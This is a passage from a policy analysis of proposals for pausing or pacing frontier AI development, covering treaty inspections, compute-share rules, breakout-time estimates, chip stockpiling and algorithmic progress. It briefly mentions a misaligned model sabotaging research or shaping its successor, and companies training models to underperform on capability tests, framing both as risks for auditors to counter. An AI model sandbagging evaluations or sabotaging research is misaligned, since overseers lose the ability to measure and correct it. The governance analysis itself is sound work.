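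The law might do more than any of these checks. Scher estimates, while calling the figure speculative, that credibly enforced criminal penalties would reduce frontier research effort to 1–10 percent of its previous level. This would be less reassuring if AI systems could do the work of the researchers who left.

### Changing the rules and responding to violations

The head of the technical agency could change the training limits, the cluster limit or the boundaries of restricted research immediately if a delay would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the agreement's Executive Council approved it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. Other members could recommend amendments but not vote on them. The earlier version had a council of 15 countries that decided most matters by majority vote.

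A small council can act quickly and gives both powers a reason to join. But if a discovery made the training limit too loose, the country that benefited from it could veto a stricter limit after a month.

A government that suspects a violation would notify the accused country, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation were unsatisfactory, the council could order an inspection, and the accused country would have to open the site within 24 hours. Iran had up to 24 days to resolve similar concerns under the nuclear deal. However, the council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections on their own territory. MIRI's team modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives the accused country no right to refuse. Scher notes, though, that no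 member has ever used the convention's procedure.

If the council found a violation, it could require more monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. A member could also take such action without the council's approval if it had credible evidence that someone was doing forbidden development or "imminently intends" to. The action would have to be necessary and proportionate and, except in emergencies, come after milder measures. The council would review it afterwards, but MIRI says the council governs by unanimous consensus, so either power could block a finding against itself.

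MIRI's team argues that no agreement can stop a state from protecting itself, and that stating the threat of Protective Actions openly makes it a better deterrent. The team set short deadlines, hoping governments would wait for a ruling before acting. The draft would still permit a much stronger response to preparation than general treaty law does. In the Danube case, Hungary was not even entitled to end the treaty while Czechoslovakia was still building its canal.

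The draft also requires a withdrawing country to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, to remove its covered clusters from its territory or permanently disable them. This prevents the country from using the notice period to prepare for a large run, at least with chips that the inspectors know about. The country would remain subject to Protective Actions after leaving.

### Four ways to pace American companies

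The AI Futures Project would regulate how companies use their resources. Under its first option, a company could use its compute only to serve outside customers and would have to leave the rest idle. This would prevent frontier training, but the company could still prepare for the end of the pause by making its models cheaper to run or, if the rule were loosely enforced, by stockpiling data. The project sees this option as a stopgap that the government could impose with almost no preparation.

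The second option sets minimum shares of compute for certain uses. A company might have to use 70 percent of its compute for outside customers and 25 percent for published safety research, which would leave 5 percent for improving capabilities. The project's model assumes that the safety research would also advance capabilities as much as spending another 5 percent of compute on them directly. To keep the shares meaningful, companies would have to promise not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from others.

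A limit set as a share of a company's compute allows more capabilities research as the company's total compute grows. Suppose capabilities research takes up 66 percent of a company's compute, as in the illustration by Dean and Larsen. If a rule cut that to 5 percent but the company's total compute doubled every six months, its compute for capabilities would return to the original amount in about 22 months. The AI Futures Project therefore wants auditors to measure the capabilities of companies' models, including unreleased ones, so that the government can adjust the shares. A limit in FLOP, like MIRI's, does not rise with total compute, although better algorithms weaken both kinds of limit.

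The third option is a minimum age for the models that companies use in AI research. If the minimum were nine months, a model that finished training on 1 January could serve customers immediately but could not help build its successor until 1 October. The public would probably get access to each model before its developer could use it for research. The rule would also delay any attempt by a misaligned model to sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals.

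This rule would have little effect if AI systems contributed little to AI research, and a large effect if they were about to make it much faster. People who doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly could therefore accept the rule, expecting to lose little. But auditors would have to decide which activities count as AI research, and the proposal does not specify whether further post-training restarts the nine months. If it does not, a company could keep using an old model while continuing to improve it. The project recommends choosing either this option or the minimum shares.

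The fourth option is a ceiling on risk. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how likely each company's work was to cause an existential catastrophe, and the government would require that risk to stay below a limit, such as 1 percent a month. A company could then move faster when it had good evidence of safety, or lower its risk by using a safer but less efficient design. The project considers this the best option in principle but the hardest to carry out.

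In its own example, such a ceiling could allow three companies to each run a 1 percent risk every month for 18 months, which would give them a combined chance of about 42 percent of causing a catastrophe. Over 30 months, the figure would be about 60 percent, so a monthly limit has to become stricter if the dangerous period gets longer. The project acknowledges that 1 percent is enormous compared with the standard for aircraft, which is one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. It still considers the ceiling an improvement because it assumes a 75 percent risk at full speed.

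The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has proposed a conditional version of the resource approach. Companies would move compute and staff to new applications or safety work only if automated AI research passed a threshold for severe risk. Both designs are attempts to define "pacing" precisely, because the idea has more support than agreement about what it means. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "no one knows what that means" and calls many of the available mechanisms flawed.

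### Publishing safety research instead of classifying it

A minimum share for safety research gives companies a reason to relabel other research as safety research. Auditors would struggle to stop this, because companies know far more about their own work and most projects mix safety with other aims. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it safer and easier to sell. The AI Futures Project would therefore have auditors check whether the company had published the work, which is much easier than deciding what kind of work it was.

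Suppose a company spends $10 million of its safety compute on a training method that is worth $30 million to it and to each of its rivals. If it keeps the method secret, it gains $20 million and its rivals gain nothing. If it has to publish, it still gains $20 million, but each rival gains $30 million, which leaves the company $10 million behind. When publication is required, a company that mainly wants to beat its competitors would therefore have little reason to disguise capability research as safety research.

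But the rule does not remove the incentive entirely. The company has to spend the compute on published research anyway, so it may prefer a method that improves everyone's products to safety work that improves none. The project proposes starting with a safety share of about 5 percent, low enough to be harmless even if all of it went to capabilities. The government would raise the share towards 25 percent only if the research produced more safety than capability progress.

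Complete openness would also make the research less useful, because companies would keep their best code out of any experiment they had to publish. The project would require them to publish all results but let them withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's design. Researchers could ask the auditors for further exceptions. The auditors would see the full records and make sure that any advance in capabilities became public.

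This approach suits a slowdown better than a halt. The main worry in a slowdown may be that one company gains a secret lead, which publication turns into a shared gain, but in a halt a shared gain in capabilities is still a failure. The MIRI draft therefore forbids publishing prohibited research, so an act that the AI Futures Project would require of a company could breach MIRI's rules.

By November 2026, two of the project's researchers, Dean and Larsen, had returned to classification. They propose capping capabilities research at, for example, 15 percent of a company's compute, and roughly estimate that such a cap from January 2027 would delay an explosion in AI capabilities by a year. Companies would publish descriptions of a random sample of their other projects, perhaps 30 every two weeks, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If mislabelled projects used 10 percent of the compute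 for these other projects, the chance that a sample of 30 would include at least one is 1 − 0.9^30, or 96 percent. At 2 percent, it would be 45 percent. Someone would still have to recognise a mislabelled project from the company's own description.

### The same acts under each proposal

The difference between a list of forbidden acts and a limit on resources is easiest to see in particular cases:

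| Act | MIRI draft | Minimum shares (70% and 25%) | Nine-month rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden | Allowed within the remaining 5% | Allowed if no newer model helps |
| Testing a much more efficient training method on eight chips | Probably forbidden, although the chips need no declaration | Allowed within the 5%, or as safety research if published | Allowed if no newer model helps |
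| Publishing that method | Probably forbidden | Required if it came from the safety share | No rule |
| Selling access to an existing model | Allowed on monitored chips | Counts towards the 70% | Allowed |
| Using a month-old model to design its successor | Forbidden if the research is prohibited | Allowed within the 5% | Forbidden |

A single experiment can breach MIRI's rules, and one file of code might be enough to prove it. Minimum shares apply to a company's compute as a whole, so no experiment is a breach by itself, and an auditor has to know the company's total compute and how it used nearly all of it. MIRI's rules therefore put more pressure on individual researchers, while minimum shares require better records of compute use. Limits on resources also let companies choose the most promising work for their remaining compute, so progress would probably fall by less than compute does.

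The two approaches could be stages of one policy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, responds for the AI Futures Project to an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States negotiates an international deal, such as the MIRI agreement. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead.

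### Objections and replies

Restrictions on research threaten civil liberties more directly than limits on compute do. The MIRI draft would restrict teaching and publication, monitor where some researchers work and let foreign officials interview them. One precedent for the research rules is the classification of privately created nuclear information from the moment it exists, but the draft's commentary notes that American courts have never settled whether the government may do this. Scher warns that governments could use such powers for repression or to suppress legitimate research.

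MIRI's team accepts that its measures could serve authoritarian purposes but argues that the current course is worse, because a handful of people might gain unrivalled power if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it. The team suggests international control, narrow powers and transparency as safeguards. This argument will persuade people who expect superintelligence soon, but for others the powers are a definite drawback with only a speculative benefit. The AI Futures Project's compute rules avoid most of this problem because they apply to companies and leave researchers free to publish.

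Another objection is that a ban on AI research would also stop research on making AI safe. Safety researchers also train models and look for better methods, and they may learn more from capable models than from weak ones. The MIRI draft allows exceptions, including larger training runs for safety evaluations. But its authors doubt that more capable AI systems can be trusted to solve the safety problem. They think early systems may not be good enough, and stronger ones would be dangerous before anyone knew how to control them. They would rather give human researchers more time, possibly decades.

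Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models the opposite approach, in which a company devotes more compute to safety while continuing its capabilities research. If the company diverts this compute from serving customers, and diverts most of it early, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent under more optimistic assumptions. The best rule that also cuts capabilities research lowers the probability by at most one more percentage point. But Gan assumes that more safety compute produces knowledge that reduces the danger, which MIRI's team doubts. Gan also finds that committing to fixed shares in advance has little downside, unless safety work also advances capabilities.

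Companies could also try to game the rules. If the government tightened the shares whenever models became more capable, a company might train its models to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could detect this by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks and by using AI systems to search the company's research for signs of such a plan. Misreported compute is harder to rule out. Dean and Larsen concede their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they think stronger audits could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company that reported using 15 percent for capabilities might be using 21 percent.

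All these options depend on auditors who understand the work and can resist pressure from the companies. The AI Futures Project considers this a serious weakness of the risk ceiling, because a biased judgment would be hard to prove. It has more confidence in compute shares, because false figures are easier to expose, and suggests that staff interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough if the penalties were harsh. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that even a delay on the internal use of new models requires verified accounts of compute, because a company could otherwise break the rule on chips its auditors don't monitor.

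## Buying chips and building data centres during a halt

A developer can obey every limit on training during a halt and still end it with several times as much compute. Unless the agreement restricts chips, acquiring that compute counts only as preparation.

### A breakout time for AI

The negotiators of the Iran deal expressed preparation as a time to a bomb. A simple equivalent for AI is:

T = C / (N × s × A)

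*C* is the compute needed to train the forbidden model with the methods known when the halt begins, *N* is the number of chips, and *s* is the speed each chip achieves in practice. *A* is algorithmic efficiency, which starts at 1 and rises as methods improve.

Suppose training the forbidden model takes 10^27 FLOP, twice what the research group Epoch AI estimates for xAI's Grok 4. A developer has 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations per second, or about 40 percent of the peak speed of an Nvidia H100. Together they perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second, so the run takes 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days. Doubling either the number of chips or the efficiency cuts this to 145 days.

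The leading developers have far more chips than that. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for December 2025 in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of H100s with the same computing power. The formula turns them into breakout times:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | Time for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 17 days |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 18 days |
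| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 24 days |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 29 days |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 47 days |

These times are optimistic, because no developer could easily use all its chips, spread across many sites, for one run. But a single site might be enough. Anthropic and Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle, which Epoch AI estimates at about 700,000 H100-equivalents, would need 41 days.

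A halt would keep such a run a year away only if it left each developer with no more than about 79,000 H100s, less than 5 percent of what OpenAI was using. Freezing stocks at their 2025 level would leave far too many chips. Further growth would make little difference, since doubling OpenAI's compute would shorten the run by only about eight days. If the dangerous model needed 10^29 FLOP, however, OpenAI would take about four and a half years to train it with its 2025 chips, and doubling them would cut that by more than two years.

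How much new chips matter therefore depends on *C*, which nobody knows. The inspectors in Iran had an agreed figure for how much uranium a bomb needs, whereas *C* is a guess about a model that nobody has trained. The formula also leaves out the time needed to collect data, debug code and repeat failed runs, though a developer that used the halt to prepare would have done much of this already.

### How fast compute is growing

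By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s, and the world's stock had tripled within the year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts growth at 2.6-fold in a year, or a doubling about every nine months. Some developers' compute has grown faster; OpenAI's quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025.

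The five developers in the table probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use from cloud companies. A developer could therefore multiply its compute during a halt by renting more, even if no new chips were made. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. A rule against buying chips would not cover such a deal, so a limit would have to include all the compute a developer can use.

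### Gan's model of a secret advance

The formula describes a single developer, whereas Gan's model has a halted leader and a follower six months behind. Capability runs from 0, for an AI that automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, for an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer.

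In a simplified version with a constant research speed, the follower catches a halted leader after T months:

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

*G* is the gap, *a* is what the follower gains each month from its own research, and *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Suppose the follower is 30 points behind, gains 1 point a month from research and closes 13 percent of the remaining gap each month through diffusion. It initially gains 4.9 points a month, a rate that would close the gap in about six months. But diffusion adds less as the gap shrinks, so catching up with the halted leader takes about 12 months.

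In the full model, Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year while compute doubles every six months. As a result, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.7 months over a two-year pause with no cheating. After one year it is 8.6 months, so inspectors who take ten months to detect cheating would be fast enough at the start of the pause but not a year later.

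### Why cooperation ends at month 18.9

In Gan's example, cooperation breaks down when monitoring becomes too expensive. Each country gets 2.5 if both keep the halt and 1 if they race openly. A country that advances secretly gets 3.2 if its rival does not respond in time. The rival gets 0.6 if it keeps waiting, so once it discovers the cheating, it would rather restart its own programme and race.

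A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it escapes detection and 1 if it does not. On average, cheating yields more than the 2.5 from complying only if the chance of escape is above 68 percent. If inspectors would make an average of *m* findings a month, the country goes undetected for *w* months with probability e^(−*mw*). For that probability to fall to 68 percent or lower, *mw* must be at least 0.383.

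Monitoring costs each country 27*m*. Neither will pay more than 1.5, the difference in value between a halt and a race, so *m* cannot exceed 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Adequate monitoring is therefore worth its cost only if the response window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months in month 18.9.

Even before then, this monitoring offers little protection. It makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68 percent of the time. If both countries spent their entire gain from the halt on monitoring, a follower that cheated on the first day would still succeed 51 percent of the time. A government that expected a rival's success to be disastrous would want cheating to succeed much less often.

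Gan varies the assumptions, and some of them move the date a long way:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months after cheating is found | 10.9 |
| The follower has the leader's compute and relies on its own research | Never |
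| The leader would win 55 percent of control in a race, not half | 10.8 |
| The agreement also commits both countries to equal safety research | 25.5 |
| Going from 0 to 1 at full speed takes 36 months, not 18 | 19.1 |

Gan says there is no evidence to guide the values behind the payoffs, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. In Gan's model, compute grows fourfold per year, which matches OpenAI's recent growth but is faster than the world's. Slower growth would make the date later. The shrinking window is a more robust result, because it appears in every variant where the countries have any time to respond.

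Whether a shorter window is dangerous depends on what a cheating follower gains by overtaking the leader. Gan sets the payoffs as though passing the halted leader were decisive. But in the same model, if a follower cheats from the first day of a 36-month halt and the leader never responds, the leader still reaches the top of the scale first after restarting on schedule. A growing stock of chips is therefore a serious threat only if the follower can benefit from a temporary lead, for example by using it to coerce or attack the leader.

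### Stockpiling before the 2025 export controls

Chinese companies' orders for Nvidia's H20 show how buyers can stockpile chips when they expect a restriction. Nvidia designed the H20 to be weak enough to sell in China under US export controls. According to Nikkei Asia's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*, the three companies began preparing in 2024 for Washington to restrict this chip too. They asked Nvidia to deliver about a million H20s, roughly a year's supply, ideally by the end of May 2025. One source valued the rush orders at more than $12 billion. Liu's *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion* reported that these and other Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025.

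In April the US government began to require a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chips. Chips worth several billion dollars had already shipped, but fewer than the million requested. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia expected the restriction to cost it $5.5 billion.

An H20 has about a tenth of the computing power of an H100 for training. The full million H20s would have equalled about 100,000 H100s, enough to complete the 10^27 FLOP run in about 290 days.

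The companies had made no promise to limit their purchases, and the restriction came from a rival government. One Chinese technology executive told Nikkei Asia, "it wasn't banned at the time, and given its strong performance, why not?" The companies also needed chips to serve their customers, because demand had surged after the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In February, Tencent began adding DeepSeek's technology to its WeChat app. A test based on intention would not have worked here, because the companies were both stockpiling and meeting real demand.

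Talks about a halt would probably start a similar rush. Governments could make the rush pointless by basing each party's allowance on the chips it had before the talks began, and by counting undelivered orders against that allowance.

The allowance would also have to cover rented chips. In November 2026, Chinese companies that feared new US restrictions were trying to reserve Nvidia capacity in data centres abroad, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). The article relies on three anonymous sources and gives no amounts.

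A large stock of chips is not always a sign of preparation. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong. If each is at least as fast as an H100, they could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about 48 days. But they were there because Beijing was reluctant to let Chinese companies depend more on American technology. A rival that knew only the number of chips could easily have mistaken the stock for preparation.

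### Freezing chip stocks

A freeze would bar each party from adding compute after a set date. In Gan's model, this would stop the response window from shrinking. Compliance would also be fairly easy to judge, because a new data centre would be a breach whatever its planned use.

The limit would have to be set in computing power, not number of chips. Otherwise an H20 would count for as much as an H100, and a company could replace old chips with much faster ones without exceeding the limit. The limit would also need a definition of which products count. Reuters reported in *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) that by October 2026 the three companies had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's new RTX PRO 5500 graphics cards, with a total list price of over $35 billion. A freeze that covered only specialised data-centre chips might miss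 these cards.

A freeze also preserves the leader's advantage. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest in the world, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. China would have good reason to reject a rule that made such differences permanent. But letting the follower catch up in compute would make cheating more dangerous. In Gan's model, a follower that has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind in capability needs only 4.4 months to overtake it. At the example's monitoring cost, the two countries could not sustain an agreement at all, though at half that cost they could start one.

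Slowing the diffusion of the leader's methods can also lengthen the response window. Gan finds that halving diffusion adds 2.9 months to the follower's initial catch-up time, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months. The comparison leaves out the cost of each measure, but it suggests that a leader worried about a rival's data centres should also protect its own methods.

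### Registering chips

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide register of compute that tracks chips from the factory to the user. Sellers would have to check who their customers were and where the chips ended up. The proposal also includes limits on production. MIRI's draft treaty also requires registration of clusters above a set size.

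In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, each side declares its compute and inspectors count the chips. Training takes place only in data centres that the inspectors audit.

By September 2026, Epoch AI was using public information to track 86 data-centre sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute. Anyone compiling a register would have to find the rest, including many smaller sites. They would also have to record both the owner and the user of each chip, because OpenAI owns almost none of the chips it uses.

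A party could register all its chips and still have a breakout time of only days. To prevent this, the parties could let registered stocks grow only until breakout time fell to an agreed minimum. If they feared a run of 10^28 FLOP and wanted six months' warning, each developer could use up to about 1.6 million H100s. If algorithmic efficiency doubled, the allowance would fall to about 800,000, and developers would have to switch off chips they had bought lawfully. They would resist this and have an incentive to hide efficiency gains.

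Al Ramiah and colleagues would also build limits into the hardware. A chip might stop working unless the authorities renewed its licence, or it might connect only to a fixed set of other chips, which would make it hard to use in a large training run. This would allow growth with less risk, but they acknowledge that some of these mechanisms are not ready for use.

### Allowing growth for customers

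Most AI compute is used for things other than frontier training, and about a billion people use OpenAI's products. Freezing the supply of compute would raise prices for all users, including hospitals and small businesses that have no prospect of training a frontier model. It would also make a halt harder to sustain politically.

This argument is weaker in the first months of a halt. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for research and development and half for serving users. If a halt ended all the research and development, the company could double its service to customers without new chips. With demand growing 2.6-fold a year, that extra capacity would last almost nine months. A halt that allowed some research would free less compute, and demand might grow faster, but a short freeze would hurt customers less than it first appears.

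The type of chip also matters. The H20 has about 20 percent of an H100's capability for running models but only 10 percent for training them. A company that served its customers with 500,000 H20s instead of 100,000 H100s could provide the same service with half the training power, so its breakout time would be twice as long. A halt could allow growth in chips of this kind while freezing the number of chips best suited to training. The distinction isn't clean, because developers also run models to generate training material, but inspectors could partly check a company's claim that its chips are for customers by looking at the hardware.

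A reasonable rule for a short halt would therefore allow declared growth in computing capacity and treat undeclared chips as a breach. A halt lasting several years would also need a limit on total capacity, because growth that makes little difference in the first six months could remove most of the time to respond to a breach by the third year.

### Compute overhang

If developers accumulate chips during a halt but may not use them for training, they build up a compute overhang, meaning they have far more computing power than their permitted training runs have used. Critics of a halt argue that lifting it would release all of this compute at once, so capabilities would jump and researchers would miss the intermediate models from which they might have learned to control stronger ones.

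At 2.6-fold growth a year, the stock would be nearly seven times as large after two years and nearly 120 times as large after five. Gan's model illustrates how a larger stock could speed up development after a pause. In the model, a full-speed programme takes 18 months to get from automated engineering to superhuman science if it starts immediately, 11.2 months if it starts after a one-year pause, and 6.5 months if it starts after a two-year pause.

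Historical examples of such jumps are scarce, and *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* concludes that overhang is uncommon. Land speed records are a partial case, but the jump did not last and few people put much effort into the technology. AI might differ, according to a reader's comment on the blog of the research group AI Impacts, because its bottleneck may be compute, which keeps getting cheaper during a pause. For many other technologies, the bottleneck is research on the technology itself, which stops.

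How much the stock of AI chips would grow during a halt depends partly on demand. Developers would need fewer chips for training, so manufacturers might invest less. But the leading developers use less than half of AI compute, so demand from everyone else could keep the stock growing, though more slowly.

A halt can also still be worthwhile if it creates an overhang. In Gan's model, two countries restart with all the compute they have accumulated, yet a two-year pause lowers the probability of catastrophe from 80 to 7 percent because safety research continues during the pause. This result assumes that the danger ends once either country reaches the top of the scale. If the other country's programme remains dangerous until it also reaches the top, the pause lowers the probability only from 99 to 79 percent.

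Governments could also lift the limit gradually. If the cap on training runs doubled every three months, it would rise 120-fold in about 21 months, and researchers could test the models from each step before the next. But every party would have to keep obeying the cap while holding enough chips to go far beyond it, when breakout would be quickest, so a gradual exit would be only as reliable as the monitoring.

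It also requires the halt to end by agreement. If a party withdrew after five years, nobody could hold the others to a schedule, and the first training run might use as many chips as its owner could connect. Freezing chip stocks would make both a sudden exit and a planned one less dangerous, but it would restrict customers for years.

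## Algorithmic research below the training limit

Under a freeze on chips, researchers could still shorten breakout time by improving algorithmic efficiency. Their progress would depend on how much of their work could run on computers too small for the halt to cover.

### What past innovations cost to develop

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used to pre-train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models of their time. For each one, Barnett added up the compute used in the original paper's experiments and noted the speed of the hardware. A cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a cap of about 10^21 FLOP, the compute used to train GPT-2.

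The experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine, whose eight chips together were less than a tenth as fast as a single H100. Under the MIRI draft, anyone could carry out a training run 250 times as large without permission.

Nine of the innovations used almost no training compute. Many of these do the same mathematics more efficiently, so testing them takes only a few steps, though some of the tests need many chips. Testing ZeRO, a method for training across many chips, used hardware as fast as about 50 H100s for a negligible number of operations. A rule that counts chips would catch such an experiment, but one that counts FLOP would not.

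Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and most of the later work confirming the methods on larger models, so developers used more compute than the totals show. But they had little reason to save compute, and under a cap they would run smaller tests and give up on bad ideas sooner. Among innovations that needed training runs, the compute used grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, a typical innovation in 2028 would involve about 1,000 H100s, which inspectors could find much more easily than eight.

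The NanoGPT speedrun is a public record of what researchers can do with fixed hardware. Contestants train a small language model to a set accuracy as fast as they can on eight H100s and publish their code. The first entry, in May 2024, took 45 minutes, and by early 2025 the record was below three minutes. Eight H100s perform about 10^19 FLOP in an hour, so a single run that the MIRI draft allows without permission could use as much compute as hundreds of such hours.

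### Gains that appear only at scale

A method that wins the speedrun may be useless at the frontier. Magic, a company that builds coding models, reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that many methods that improve tiny models do not improve big ones. Other methods improve big models but not tiny ones, and these account for much of the field's past progress.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that better methods made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues investigated the sources of that gain. They removed innovations from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Together, these innovations reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. Using other research, the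 team estimated that the innovations they had not tested added less than another factor of ten, so the total gain at small scale was below 100-fold.

They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design, in models with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating the curves to the size of training runs in 2023 gives the transformer an advantage of about 350-fold. This estimate is uncertain because the models tested were thousands of times smaller than those at the frontier. A better balance between model size and amount of data added a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, the move to transformers and this better balance make up 88 percent of the gains that the team could reconstruct.

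Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, also found modest gains at small scale. They trained models with the published methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Over those six years, improvements to the models reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7, and better data reduced it by a factor of 12. They suggest that research on model design contributed mainly by making larger training runs possible.

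*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes two simple models that help to test whether these findings make research during a halt fairly harmless. Let *T* be training compute, *A* the quality of the algorithms and *C* the resulting capability. In the usual model, *C* = *A* × *T*, so better algorithms raise capability at any scale. In an extreme alternative, *C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, so better algorithms achieve nothing until there is enough compute to use them.

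If a halt holds *T* at 1 while researchers raise *A* from 1 to 8, capability rises eightfold in the first model and not at all in the second. If someone then raises *T* to 8, capability reaches 64 in both models, compared with 8 without the research. Research that depends on scale is therefore less of a threat while everyone obeys the cap, but it can be just as useful to a party preparing to break it.

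The paper also suggests that past methods may have favoured large scale because developers kept scaling up. Under a cap, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work on small computers.

### How fast efficiency is growing

The estimates differ widely. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumours of tenfold gains a year inside AI companies. The table applies four rates to the earlier example, in which 100,000 H100s take 290 days to train a forbidden model:

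| Estimate | Gain per year | Length of the 290-day run after a two-year halt |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models, 2012–2023 | At most 1.5-fold | At least 126 days |
| Patel and Han, small models, 2019–2025, including data | 1.9-fold | 82 days |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models*, 2012–2023 | 2.5-fold | 47 days |
| Rumours cited by Davidson | 10-fold | 3 days |

The lower rates apply to small models. The forbidden run would be large, so the higher rates are more relevant to it, provided that developers can still find the methods behind those rates when they can't train large models.

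Part of the highest rate may come from growth in compute. Davidson thinks companies estimate how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match their newest model. Because the newest model is also larger, this comparison overstates the gains from methods that work best at scale. In an example with invented numbers, the gain is about threefold when measured this way and 2.5-fold when compute stays fixed. Davidson concludes that the correction is probably small. It would be larger under a cap far below the frontier, like MIRI's, because researchers would lose more of the scale their methods depend on.

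The newest evidence is the pre-training losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, which its chief scientist published in November 2026 (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pre-training loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, here OpenAI's own code, before any post-training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Loss also falls when a developer uses more compute or better data, so the figures do not measure how fast efficiency grew.

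A commenter on the forum LessWrong attributes the break to OpenAI having failed to scale up pre-training for about two years (gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*). On this account, when OpenAI solved the problem, it applied two years of research at once and also had spare compute. If this is right, something similar could happen at the end of a halt, when the first large run would use all the methods that had accumulated for years with little visible effect.

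### AI agents as researchers

AI agents can already do some of this work without people. In Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, 18 models worked on a version of the speedrun that covers only the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. Across 153 runs, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, closed 82 percent of the gap to the human record in about nine days of work. The next best, Claude Opus 5, closed 54 percent. Agents have also begun to appear in the main speedrun's record, and METR's *Notes* list an April 2026 analysis that separates their contributions from people's.

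AI also seems to be speeding up work at the frontier. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week study of Anthropic by METR staff, who estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, and METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to help from AI.

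A halt would stop the training of better agents, but developers could still run more copies of the agents they already have. Scher notes that AIs that do research are easier to copy than human researchers and considerably harder to detect. One proposal would limit code to 5 percent of a new model's training data to make the model bad at AI research, but this would not affect existing models.

### Finding a method and proving that it works

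Researchers can find promising methods on a few chips that nobody is likely to notice, but they usually need a much larger computer to learn which methods work at frontier scale. This gives inspectors a second chance to catch the research, for example by checking larger runs against MIRI's list of approved methods.

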